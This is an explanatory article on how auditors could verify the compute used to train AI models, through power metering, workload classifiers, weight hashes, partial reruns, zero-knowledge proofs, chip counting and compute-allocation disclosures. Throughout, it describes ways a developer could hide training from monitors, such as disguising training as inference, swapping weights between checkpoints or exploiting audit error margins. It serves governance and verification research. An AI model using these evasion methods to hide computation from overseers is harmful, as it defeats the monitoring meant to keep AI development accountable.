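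One difficulty is that energy per FLOP varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on Nvidia's A100, the successor to the V100. It ranged from 0.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for the most efficient 8-bit operation to 19.5 for the least efficient 32-bit one, a factor of about 25. Within 16-bit arithmetic it still varied twofold, mostly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. The V100 study avoided the larger variation because it used only 16-bit arithmetic. But it also used random tokens. A model learns almost nothing from random text, so the numbers it multiplies, and therefore its energy per FLOP, may differ from those in real training.

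How a developer organises a run also affects its energy use. On a server with eight H100 chips, processing 4,096 images at a time instead of 512 cut the energy used to train an image classifier by three quarters. If both runs did the same amount of training, the energy per FLOP fell by the same proportion.

The V100 study relied on the chips' built-in power sensors, which can be inaccurate. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested such sensors on more than 70 Nvidia chips and found errors of about 5% in either direction. On the A100 and H100, the sensor measures power during only a quarter of the running time. Readings for one short program on an A100 ranged from 80 to 200 watts. Over a run of several weeks, much of the sampling error should average out, but if a sensor always reads 5% low, the total for a 90-day run will also be 5% low.

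The operator also controls the software that reports these figures. A meter on the building's supply line avoids that problem, but it measures the rest of the building too. To estimate a cluster's peak power, Epoch AI, a research organisation, multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.82 to account for other hardware, then by a factor for cooling and other losses. For 10,000 chips rated at 700 watts and an assumed cooling factor of 1.2, this gives 15.3 megawatts, of which the AI chips take 7. An auditor who misjudged the other 8.3 megawatts by a fifth would misjudge the chips' consumption by almost a quarter. Rated power is only a rough guide to actual use, since the eight-chip server peaked at 18% below its rating.

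Even a perfect meter would leave room to cheat. Kimpson and colleagues worked out how much hidden computing a power reading cannot exclude, assuming that the auditor has confirmed by other means that the declared work took place. The auditor has to accept any energy total that an honest run could have produced. If the declared work actually used less than the honest maximum, the difference is available for something else:

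hidden FLOP ≤ [(e_max − e_min) × C_declared + ΔE₀] / e_hidden

Here e_max and e_min are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared FLOP, ΔE₀ is the uncertainty about idle draw and other overhead, and e_hidden is the energy per hidden FLOP. The hidden work must also fit into the chip time that the declared work leaves free.

With the A100 measurements, the worst case is hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do at full speed over the whole period in the declared 16-bit format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use faster 8-bit arithmetic. If the hidden work must also be 16-bit, which Kimpson and colleagues consider much more likely for training a leading model, the limit is 0.66. These are theoretical maximums that real programs may not be able to reach. In a practical test on an A100, however, hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity fitted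 within the energy that an honest run could have used.

The auditor can lower the limit by running the declared work again on trusted chips and measuring the resources it uses. This would lower the worst case from 1.16 to 0.34, but only if the auditor also knew the clock speed of the developer's chips, which there is no trustworthy way to observe yet. The limit falls to 0.059 under the most favourable assumptions. These figures are for a single chip, and Kimpson and colleagues leave the calculation for a whole data centre as an open problem.

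The A100 result is consistent with the 10.4% error on the V100s. The V100 study mostly measured the estimate's error for ordinary training on busy chips, while the A100 study examined what a determined cheat could do undetected. Power use is therefore a reasonable check for a company's mistakes or crude lies, but a weak one if the company planned its deception with power measurements in mind.

### Telling training from inference

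The developer in the example could still claim that its chips spent the 64 extra days on inference (running finished models). To test this, an auditor needs to know what kind of work the chips did as well as how much. Training and inference use hardware differently because both run a forward pass, but only training also runs a backward pass and updates the weights.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier built from about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. The classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads when it had not seen that kind of disguise.

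A cloud company could use this method on its customers, who don't control the machines' underlying software. It works less well on a company that owns its chips and could forge the readings. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips with a secure module that certifies its own measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues note that the tamper-resistant technology this requires does not exist yet.

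An auditor can avoid relying on a chip's own power readings by clamping a probe around its power cables. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not encountered before. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the weight update, which depends on memory speed.

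Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training hidden by three of the disguises and 48% to 88% of the training hidden by the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

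Another approach needs no examples of training. The auditor records the chip's supply current during its declared work and afterwards looks for anything different. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* with 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours when the chip did only its declared work. The method depends heavily on a clean first recording, because if the operator trains a model during that recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and miss hidden training later without any sign of a fault.

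Installing and guarding a probe on every chip would be a lot of work in a cluster of 10,000. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied what a single meter for the whole facility could detect. In a large run, the chips compute together and then exchange results, usually about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a connection slows down, and the detection program has to track it. In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs using a meter that took at least two readings a second, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

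Of eight disguises that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, only one defeated the program, though a full day of observation still exposed at least 87% of runs. In small training experiments, that disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. A developer that rented its chips would therefore need roughly two to four times as many chip-hours, which would appear on its cloud bill. These results still need testing in a real data centre. The program detects the rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can trigger it.

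False alarms are a practical problem for all these methods. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training, so an auditor checking 10,000 chips doing other work would get about 300 false alarms each time. But a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so the auditor could ignore scattered alarms and look for ones that persist across many chips at once.

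A more basic difficulty is that training and inference are growing more alike, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the boundary between them may stop being a reliable basis for regulation. On the chip, generating attempts for reinforcement learning and running a teacher model to write examples are both inference. In the hypothetical model from the earlier table, these two items made up 3.5 × 10^24 of the 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP that count under the Commission's rules. Even a perfect classifier would label both as inference, and an auditor who therefore left them out would count only 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold.

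## Showing that the computation produced this model

Regulators want to know about a particular model, but cloud bills and power readings only show what a data centre did. Suppose a developer declares a run of 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and its bills, logs and power use are all consistent with that figure. The run may be genuine, but the developer may be leaving the resulting model unused and selling another one, trained abroad with far more computing.

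An auditor could use the weights to close this gap, because their final values depend on the data, its order, the program's settings and the random starting values. The auditor would tie the computation to the model by confirming that the chips held certain weights at a certain time and that a stated procedure leads to those weights. Nobody has yet built a complete system for this, though some of the parts exist.

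### Fingerprints of the weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme based on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and in practice nobody can find a second file that gives the same string. A developer can therefore hand over the hash of a secret file now and show the file later, and the auditor can confirm that it is the same file. The scheme has four steps:

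1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip, copies the weights in its memory to the developer's storage, and records their hash where the developer cannot alter it. If the moments were predictable, the developer could load other weights just before each copy.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript. This contains the program's settings, the training data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals.
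3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of who owns which chips. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer supplies the transcript of the run it came from. A computer that both sides trust repeats parts of that run and checks that they lead to the recorded weights.

The inspectors need physical access to the chips to look for damage, because someone with unlimited time alone with a chip can defeat its security features, but doing so usually leaves damage. They don't need to see the developer's secrets. The developer first hands over only hashes of the transcript, then loads the real files onto a "trusted cluster", an isolated group of chips that both sides accept. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, runs the tests and reports a pass or a fail.

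The auditor also has to trust the chipmaker, which would sign the firmware so that chips run no other version. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. A chipmaker that colluded with the developer could include a way to turn off the recording. Many chips sold before 2023 lack the necessary security features. Because the same chips also run climate models and other scientific work, Shavit would exempt some of them from monitoring until there is a reliable way to recognise large-scale training. The guarantee would cover only the monitored chips, and accounting for the whole fleet is a separate task.

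### How many chips to inspect

Let r be the share of a company's chips that took part in a run, and w the chance that a participating chip has recorded at least one useful hash. A randomly chosen chip then exposes the run with probability r × w, and n inspections all miss it with probability (1 − r × w)^n. To find it with probability q, the inspectors need:

n ≥ ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − r × w)

Suppose a rule forbids unapproved runs above 10^25 FLOP, and a company with 100,000 chips secretly trains a model with 2 × 10^25. Inspectors have to find a hash from the second half of the run, since the company could have stopped at the limit after the first half. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second can perform 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the second half takes about 116,000 chip-days at full speed. Spread over 90 days, that is about 1,290 chips, or 1.29% of the company's total.

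If each chip records a hash every ten days on average and inspections take place every 30 days, w is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. The chance that one inspection exposes the run is 0.0129 × 0.95, or about 0.0122. For a 95% chance of catching it:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0122) ≈ 244

The inspectors would have to examine 244 chips over the 90 days, or 82 a month. This figure is cautious because it is calculated for chips running at full speed. At 40% utilisation, the run would occupy two and a half times as many chips, so 97 inspections would be enough. If the threshold and the run were both ten times larger, 23 inspections would be enough, even at full speed.

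The company would gain little by using fewer chips for longer, because each chip would then face more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that stretching a run to as much as 100 times its length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Pooling chips from several companies would work better, because each company's share of the run can be tiny. Inspectors would then have to sample from all the companies' chips together. For a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP with 90% probability would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. A 95% chance would require about 300.

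If a run is declared, the developer can tell the inspectors which chips took part, so they can go straight to those. Whether or not the run was declared, finding a hash is useful only if the inspectors can tell a true transcript from a forged one.

### Rerunning part of the training

Repeating a whole training run would take as much compute as the original. Shavit's scheme uses a test that needs less compute, taken from proof of learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 so that a model's owner could prove they had trained it. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints, runs the recorded program on the recorded data starting from the earlier one, and compares the result with the later one.

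A modest number of these checks can be enough for a long run. Cankaya calculates in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that if 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks will find at least one of them with 95% probability, however many records there are.

However, a developer may need only one false segment to cheat. Suppose a developer secretly trains a model with ten times the declared compute, then assembles a transcript of 10,000 segments. The early segments come from a small, genuine run. The developer then replaces that run's weights with the secret model's and continues training genuinely from there. Only the segment containing the swap would fail a check, and checking 300 segments at random would find it only 3% of the time.

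The auditor can improve these odds by measuring how far the weights move between each checkpoint and the next, then rerunning the segments with the largest jumps. Measuring these distances takes far less computing than a rerun. The developer might respond by spreading the change over many segments, in steps small enough to pass as numerical error. Shavit reports that other researchers have found ways to fool the original version of proof of learning. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting code and data built to fool partial reruns as an open problem.

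Verifying a developer's account is harder than settling who owns a model. The forger in an ownership dispute usually did not train the model, whereas a developer under audit did, knows its true history, and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the original run.

Shavit suggests some defences. The developer could hand over hashes of its settings and data before training starts, when it cannot yet know which weights the chips will record. This is harder in reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its training data during the run. Inspectors could also require every run to start from random weights generated by a known program. Otherwise a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each beginning where the last one stopped. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. These measures might deter a developer with a lot to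 lose from being caught, but Shavit leaves a provably secure method to future research.

### Why an honest rerun may not match

Even an honest developer who runs the same program twice can get slightly different weights, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order of addition. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. An AI chip splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order in which it combines their results can vary from run to run. The differences build up as training continues.

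An auditor can allow for this by accepting any result close enough to the recorded checkpoint, but a wide margin also makes forgery easier. A stricter option is to make the chips add in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured how much this slows training in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, using a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100 chips. Training slowed by 1.6% on texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% on texts of 8,192. The slowdown could be greater for larger models, whose developers often split each layer's arithmetic among the chips in a server. For the large data transfers this involves, the fixed-order settings that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested cut communication speed by at least 64%. They propose a custom program to avoid this loss.

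Cankaya argues that an exact rerun doesn't need the same type of chip. The developer must avoid calculations in which the order of addition depends on which unit finishes first, and must record details such as the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and how many inputs they processed together. A program on a different machine can then reproduce the original rounding exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this for inference on a model with 4 billion parameters, using an emulator not yet optimised for speed. Rerunning training would also require emulating the backward pass and the weight updates.

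Faulty hardware can also make an honest rerun fail. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, large data centres have roughly one silent error (an undetected fault, such as a flipped bit) per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the earlier 90-day run of 21.6 million chip-hours would contain about 200 to 2,000 silent errors. A single one looks the same as deliberate tampering, so inspectors cannot treat every mismatch as fraud, and a careful cheat could try to disguise tampering as hardware faults.

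### Operation counts that travel with the data

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a way to link a count of operations to a model without rerunning any of them. They would place a small, secure computer, the "guarantee processor", between each AI chip and the network, possibly inside the network card. This processor would log every operation that could have influenced the data on its chip.

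The chips first switch off and on again to clear their memory, and each guarantee processor sets its counter to zero. When one chip sends data to another, it sends its log too. The receiving chip's guarantee processor adds any chips missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for those already listed. The finished weights leave the cluster with a signed certificate that contains the combined log.

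The log has to list each chip separately to avoid counting work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips passed along a single running total, it would reach 3,000 at B, and A would then add its own 2,000 again to make 5,000. With separate entries, the log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B.

A developer could try to reset the count of training compute by saving a half-trained model, restarting the chips and loading the weights as if they were ordinary outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor vouch for the origin of large amounts of incoming data, or that the system accept such data only after a long delay. They estimate that, with a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP by restarting.

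The resulting count would not quite match the legal definition of training compute. If the processors counted every operation, the log would include work repeated to save memory, which the European Commission excludes. The log could also miss work that never led to a message, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic data on a chip that sent nothing afterwards, although the Commission counts those attempts.

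The design also assumes that each processor can count its own chip's operations accurately, using the chip's internal counters, the code the chip runs or an estimate based on power use. The H100 already has such counters, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that they were designed for debugging and that firmware can access them, so they are weak evidence if the owner wants to cheat. Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing a working version of the whole system would cost between $10 million and $100 million. If chipmakers built it into new chips instead of adding it to existing ones, the new chips could take roughly four to eight years to replace older ones in leading-edge training.

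### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a given procedure produced its model, and the auditor would see neither the training text nor the weights. The auditor wouldn't need a trusted cluster, because checking the proof takes little computation.

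Producing the proof takes a great deal of computation. Proving a single forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters took about 13 minutes on an A100 chip. Researchers have also proved a single step of a light form of fine-tuning on a model of the same size. These systems first convert the model's arithmetic into exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues estimate the overhead for a full training run at about 500,000 times the original computation.

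Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim that they can bring the overhead on training down to between 2% and 10%. In their 2026 proposal, the chips do the training in the usual way, and the developer proves only samples of it:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and a precise description of one training step.
2. The auditor picks examples at random from the dataset. The developer performs one training step on them and proves that it followed the description.
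3. During training, the chips publish hashes of six intermediate results in every layer at every step. A device on the network cables, installed by the auditor, separately hashes the traffic between machines. Without that independent record, a developer could invent consistent hashes for a run that never took place.
4. The auditor picks steps and individual numbers to check. The developer recalculates them from saved weights, then proves that they match the published hashes and follow from the described arithmetic.

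If the auditor checks 4,605 random entries in a table of results, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the table's entries is about 10^−20. If the error affects only 0.1% of them, the chance is about 1%. The proofs can also include a running total of FLOP and fail if the total exceeds a declared limit.

For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and a training budget of $100 million, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the overhead at $2 million to $10 million. Most of this is the cost of adding numbers in a fixed order, which they extrapolate from their measurements on the 7-billion-parameter model. The rest is mostly the estimated cost of hashing. The proofs would add about $326,000, but the suggested checks include proofs of only ten complete steps out of 100,000. Proving all of them would cost $1.4 billion at $14,000 a step, fourteen times as much as the training.

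The scheme therefore depends on sampling and may share the weakness of partial reruns. If a developer swapped in weights from a secret run between two steps, the auditor's checks could easily miss the swap. Other lies about the amount of computing are easier to catch. A model larger than declared wouldn't match the hashes of its starting weights, and extra training steps would produce extra network traffic. If the developer used twice as much data as declared, seven random checks would expose this with 99% probability. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a FLOP total this way costs $15,000 to $25,000, as long as the auditor's device can monitor the run's traffic.

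The proposal lists thirteen unsolved problems:

| Area | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|
| The proofs | a shortcut for checking rounded matrix multiplication; a cheaper proof of each multiply-and-add step; a proof of the backward pass |
| Repeatable arithmetic | fixed-order attention that slows the calculation by less than 5%; support for different makes of chip |
| Independent witnesses | an open-design network device fast enough for AI clusters; matching traffic to the numbers in the model; observing traffic inside a server; telling hardware faults from cheating |
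| Wider coverage | mixture-of-experts models; reinforcement learning; runs across several data centres; automatic translation of ordinary training code |

The proof of the backward pass carries the most risk. Nobody has produced one for a complete language model in the arithmetic that chips actually use, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. Their first target is a model with a million parameters, while Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. They estimate a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months.

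Even then, the first version would cover only pretraining, and would exclude mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3.

### What exists, and whom it requires one to trust

| Method | Main requirements | Whom the auditor must trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection of chips | access to the data centre | the inspectors | exists |
| Operation counters on chips | an H100 or similar chip | the chip's owner | exist, but not secure against the owner |
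| Hashes of weights recorded by chips | signed firmware, register of chips | chipmaker, keepers of the register | design |
| Partial reruns | checkpoints, trusted cluster | builders and guards of the cluster | research method with known attacks |
| Exact imitation of another chip's rounding | repeatable order of addition, detailed records of the original work | whoever runs the emulator | prototype, inference only |
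| Counts passed from chip to chip | guarantee processors, tamper-evident enclosures | makers of both, and those who approve software updates | design |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference or one fine-tuning step | large amounts of computing | the cryptography and the checking program | prototypes, up to 13 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of pretraining | fixed-order arithmetic, network device | the same, plus the maker of the device | design |

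Within one country, a regulator might trust a chipmaker or an accredited laboratory. Rival states probably wouldn't agree on either. Cankaya thinks it is close to impossible to have a processor that both sides trust, and instead proposes using at least three small clusters. The developer's side would trust one, the inspectors' side another and a third party another. All the clusters would receive the same files and run the same checks, and a result would leave the room only if every cluster produced it. The building would still need guards, because a transmitter hidden in a cluster could leak the developer's secrets.

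### An amount and a process

Recording how much computing went into a model is far easier than recording what the computing did. By Petrie and Aarne's figures, a log of operation counts for the earlier developer's 10,000 chips would be about 0.3 megabytes. They also sketch a fuller log that describes each calculation and data transfer. At their estimate of 10 kilobytes per second per chip, this log would reach about 780 terabytes over 90 days.

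The fuller record is useful because a FLOP total is compatible with almost any result. Ten thousand chips could perform 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days whether they were training a language model or multiplying random numbers. If verification succeeded completely, the auditor would know which procedure and data produced the weights. From that record, the auditor could calculate the training compute under any of the counting rules, see how much of the training was reinforcement learning, and search the data for content such as code that exploits security flaws. The auditor could also confirm that the weights submitted for testing came from the run.

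However, the record would start with the dataset and wouldn't necessarily show where the data came from. If a stronger model wrote the training text, the compute used to write it would be missing from the record unless the auditor traced that too.

A verified record would not measure the model's ability either. Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical companies with equal compute and very different models, could both prove every step of their training. The auditor would see that Birch's model was trained on software security tasks and might well be suspicious, but could not work out from the settings, data and weights whether it had learned to break into a program. Someone would still have to test the model by giving it programs to attack. Shavit notes that researchers cannot yet reliably predict such abilities from the trends that link compute to training results. Baker and colleagues likewise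 treat it as a separate question whether even a perfectly verified limit on operations addresses the danger that prompted it.

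## Looking for computing that was not reported

The checks described so far all begin with a run the developer has declared. Alder's run of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP could pass all of them even if Alder had rented another 10,000 chips abroad and trained a second model on them, because the second run would not change the evidence for the first.

To test whether Alder's report is complete, the auditor needs an independent count of all the chips Alder could have used and an account of what those chips were doing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the work the same way. Auditors first confirm that the company used the chips they can see as it claims, and then that it is not running any hidden chips.

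### The balance method

The auditor adds up all the hours that a company's chips were available in some period and subtracts the hours whose use they have verified:

unexplained chip-hours = total chip-hours − verified chip-hours

If the remainder is too small for a run of concern, no such run took place on those chips. The auditor can conclude this without searching for a run or knowing what one would look like. Scher and Thiergart's treaty calculation, mentioned earlier, depends on this subtraction.

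Subtracting verified chip-hours from the total is safer than subtracting FLOP, because a company hiding a run can choose its own utilisation and number format. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Over 90 days, it has 216 million chip-hours. If auditors verify 205 million, 11 million (about 5%) remain. At 60% utilisation, those hours could yield 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 4.8 × 10^25 in 8-bit arithmetic. The auditors can therefore rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP in that period, but not one of 10^25. To rule out the smaller run, they would have to reduce the unverified chip-hours to about 1% of the total.

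The remainders from four such quarters in a row would leave room for 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, so a company could fit in the larger run by spreading it over all four.

A mistake in the total distorts the result even more. If the auditors overlooked one building with 10,000 chips, they would miss 21.6 million chip-hours, twice the remainder they had calculated. An auditor who accepts the company's word that some chips stood idle is also counting that time as verified, even though idle chips are the best place to hide a run. Auditors can resolve most of these problems with a power meter.

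*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way for an operator to prove that no undeclared work ran on a cluster the auditor knows about, using a record of the data going in and out. The proposal doesn't cover clusters the auditor has never heard of, and neither does *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for verifying agreements between rival states. The draft's author calls secret data centres a very important problem and expects the solutions to be more political than technical.

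### Counting the chips

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a search for unreported computing can begin with their sales records. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that inspectors could verify the amount and allocation of computing now or in the near future, partly because few companies have computing on this scale. However, a sales record shows only the first buyer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that manufacturers lose track of chips after shipping them.

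The company that owns a chip may also not be the one using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers use, and treats this separately from how much they own because some of them rent most of their chips from other companies. An auditor who counted only the chips a developer bought could miss most of the computing it uses.

A register of clusters would help find unreported computing. In October 2023, a US executive order required companies to report the location and size of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even under the order, a company would not have had to report a cluster half that size, which could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in about two months at 40% utilisation.

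Cloud companies could fill part of this gap by identifying their customers, much as banks do. They already know who pays them, but that may be a reseller or a shell company, so they would have to ask who is behind a large order. A developer could also split its work into pieces that each look too small to matter. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, concludes that cloud companies could probably detect this. Reports from different providers would still have to be combined, since a customer who rents 5,000 chips from each of six companies may not stand out at any of them. Chips spread across providers are poorly suited to one large pretraining run, but they would work well enough for writing synthetic data or generating reinforcement learning attempts.

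The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US export officials have inspected, shows how hard it can be to establish who controls a set of chips. In November 2026 the company said it had hired an American law firm to lead a census of its chips. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Hires US Law Firm to Audit GPUs*, which draws on Reuters, reports that Megaspeed's American and Australian affiliates had the same sole officer, whose listed home address was a small shop in rural Australia. This is not evidence of wrongdoing, and the company says it takes export rules extremely seriously. But an auditor with only the company filings would have learned very little about who was using the chips.

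Satellite images and electricity records can reveal an unregistered building. An H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including the allowances used earlier for other hardware and cooling. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP over 90 days, at 40% utilisation, would take about 32,500 chips and 50 megawatts. A new site of that size needs a substantial grid connection and a lot of cooling equipment, which would be hard to conceal. If the developer spread the run over a year, it would need only 8,000 chips and 12 megawatts, and the site could be mistaken for an ordinary data centre. Inside a known campus with a million chips, even 50 megawatts would be about 3% of the power use, well within the uncertainty about overheads.

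These methods work best on buildings that are supposed to be shut down. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

Employees may know about a run that no outside record reveals. A large run involves engineers, data-centre technicians and people who approve the spending, and any of them might notice that it is missing from a report. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from a group best known for its AI forecasts, suggests that interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify how a company divides its computing if the penalties for lying were harsh, though it says auditors with extensive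 access inside the company would be better. A tip can direct auditors to a particular building or project. A lack of tips is much weaker evidence about whether a run was hidden, because a technician may see busy chips without knowing what runs on them, and those who do know may fear for their jobs.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project proposed that AI companies account for all their computing, including any outside declared runs. Under what Lifland calls "verified compute allocation disclosures", companies would regularly report how they divide their computing among purposes, and outside auditors would check the reports. The aim is "pacing", or delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability.

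Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a procedure. Each company would log every job in a database, with its chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. Other entries would depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | What else the log would contain |
|---|---|
| Research and development | owner of the job; code and datasets; any jobs or AI agents it started; any agent that started it |
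| Serving customers | customer's account; model; tokens processed; transcript, if the company keeps one; whether the exchange feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | the same, plus any AI research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | owner; model; tokens processed; transcript, where the company keeps one; work being monitored |

Reinforcement learning attempts cannot be distinguished from ordinary inference by power readings, but an honest log would identify them in the entry on whether a job feeds into training.

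The company would next convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then decide which jobs count as "capabilities" work. Dean and Larsen define this broadly, as any computing that helps make models more capable, even if it also serves safety. It includes training, experiments with new algorithms, and generating or filtering data. They concede that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. Finally, the company would estimate how much of its capacity was idle because chips were kept as spares, were stopped by breakdowns, or sat in newly delivered racks.

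In their example of a finished disclosure, 64% of the computing goes to capabilities research and development, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% is idle. Anthropic has already published a similar but much less detailed breakdown. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's share-sale documents split a computing bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of the year. Most of it went to research and development, and by the company's estimate less than a third went to serving customers. To use the balance method, an auditor would need the split in chip-hours instead of dollars, because prices differ between contracts.

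Dean and Larsen suggest a new disclosure every two weeks that gives the method, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimate of the error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to their computing. If mislabelled work made up a tenth of the computing outside that category, 30 draws would have a 96% chance of including some of it. If it made up 2%, the chance would be about 45%. In either case, a reader would still have to recognise the mislabelled work from its description.

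It is still undecided who would do the auditing. The AI Futures Project considers private auditors certified by the government, a government agency, and representatives of rival companies. Their access could be limited to public documents, match the employee-level access that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has at Anthropic, or include direct monitoring of the network. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the results in documents where false statements carry penalties, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial disclosures. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully to protect themselves.

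### What an error of 6% could hide

Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tries hard to cheat. This is an estimate for a proposed system, and they do not define in their summary what the 6% is a share of. Since the disclosures divide up all of a company's computing, it probably means that up to 6% of the total could be missing or in the wrong category.

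To see what that would mean, consider an illustrative company with one million H100-class chips running at 40% utilisation for a year:

10^6 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP

Six percent of this is about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for seven runs at the Californian threshold or more than seventy at the European one. If the 6% applied only to the capabilities category in Dean and Larsen's example, it would still be enough for four runs of 10^26 FLOP. A company using 6% of its chips would finish a secret run of that size in about seven weeks.

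To rule out a single run of 10^26 FLOP over the year, the auditor would need an error below 0.8%. A 6% error would be enough for a company with fewer than about 130,000 of these chips. The same percentage error therefore becomes less useful as fleets grow, unless the size of a concerning run grows too.

An error of 6% is small when judging a company's priorities. In another of Dean and Larsen's examples, a company that has agreed to slow down uses 20% of its computing for capabilities work, down from about two thirds. An auditor who was off by six percentage points could still easily tell these two shares apart.

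The proposers are mainly interested in that second kind of question. Larsen and Dean (2026), in a blog post also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, discuss capping capabilities work at 15% of compute. At the illustrative company, the cap would permit about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP a year, or nineteen runs of 10^26, so one extra run would not defeat the cap's purpose. An error of six percentage points would matter more, since a company that reported 15% might really be at 21%, which is 40% over the cap but still only about a third of the original share.

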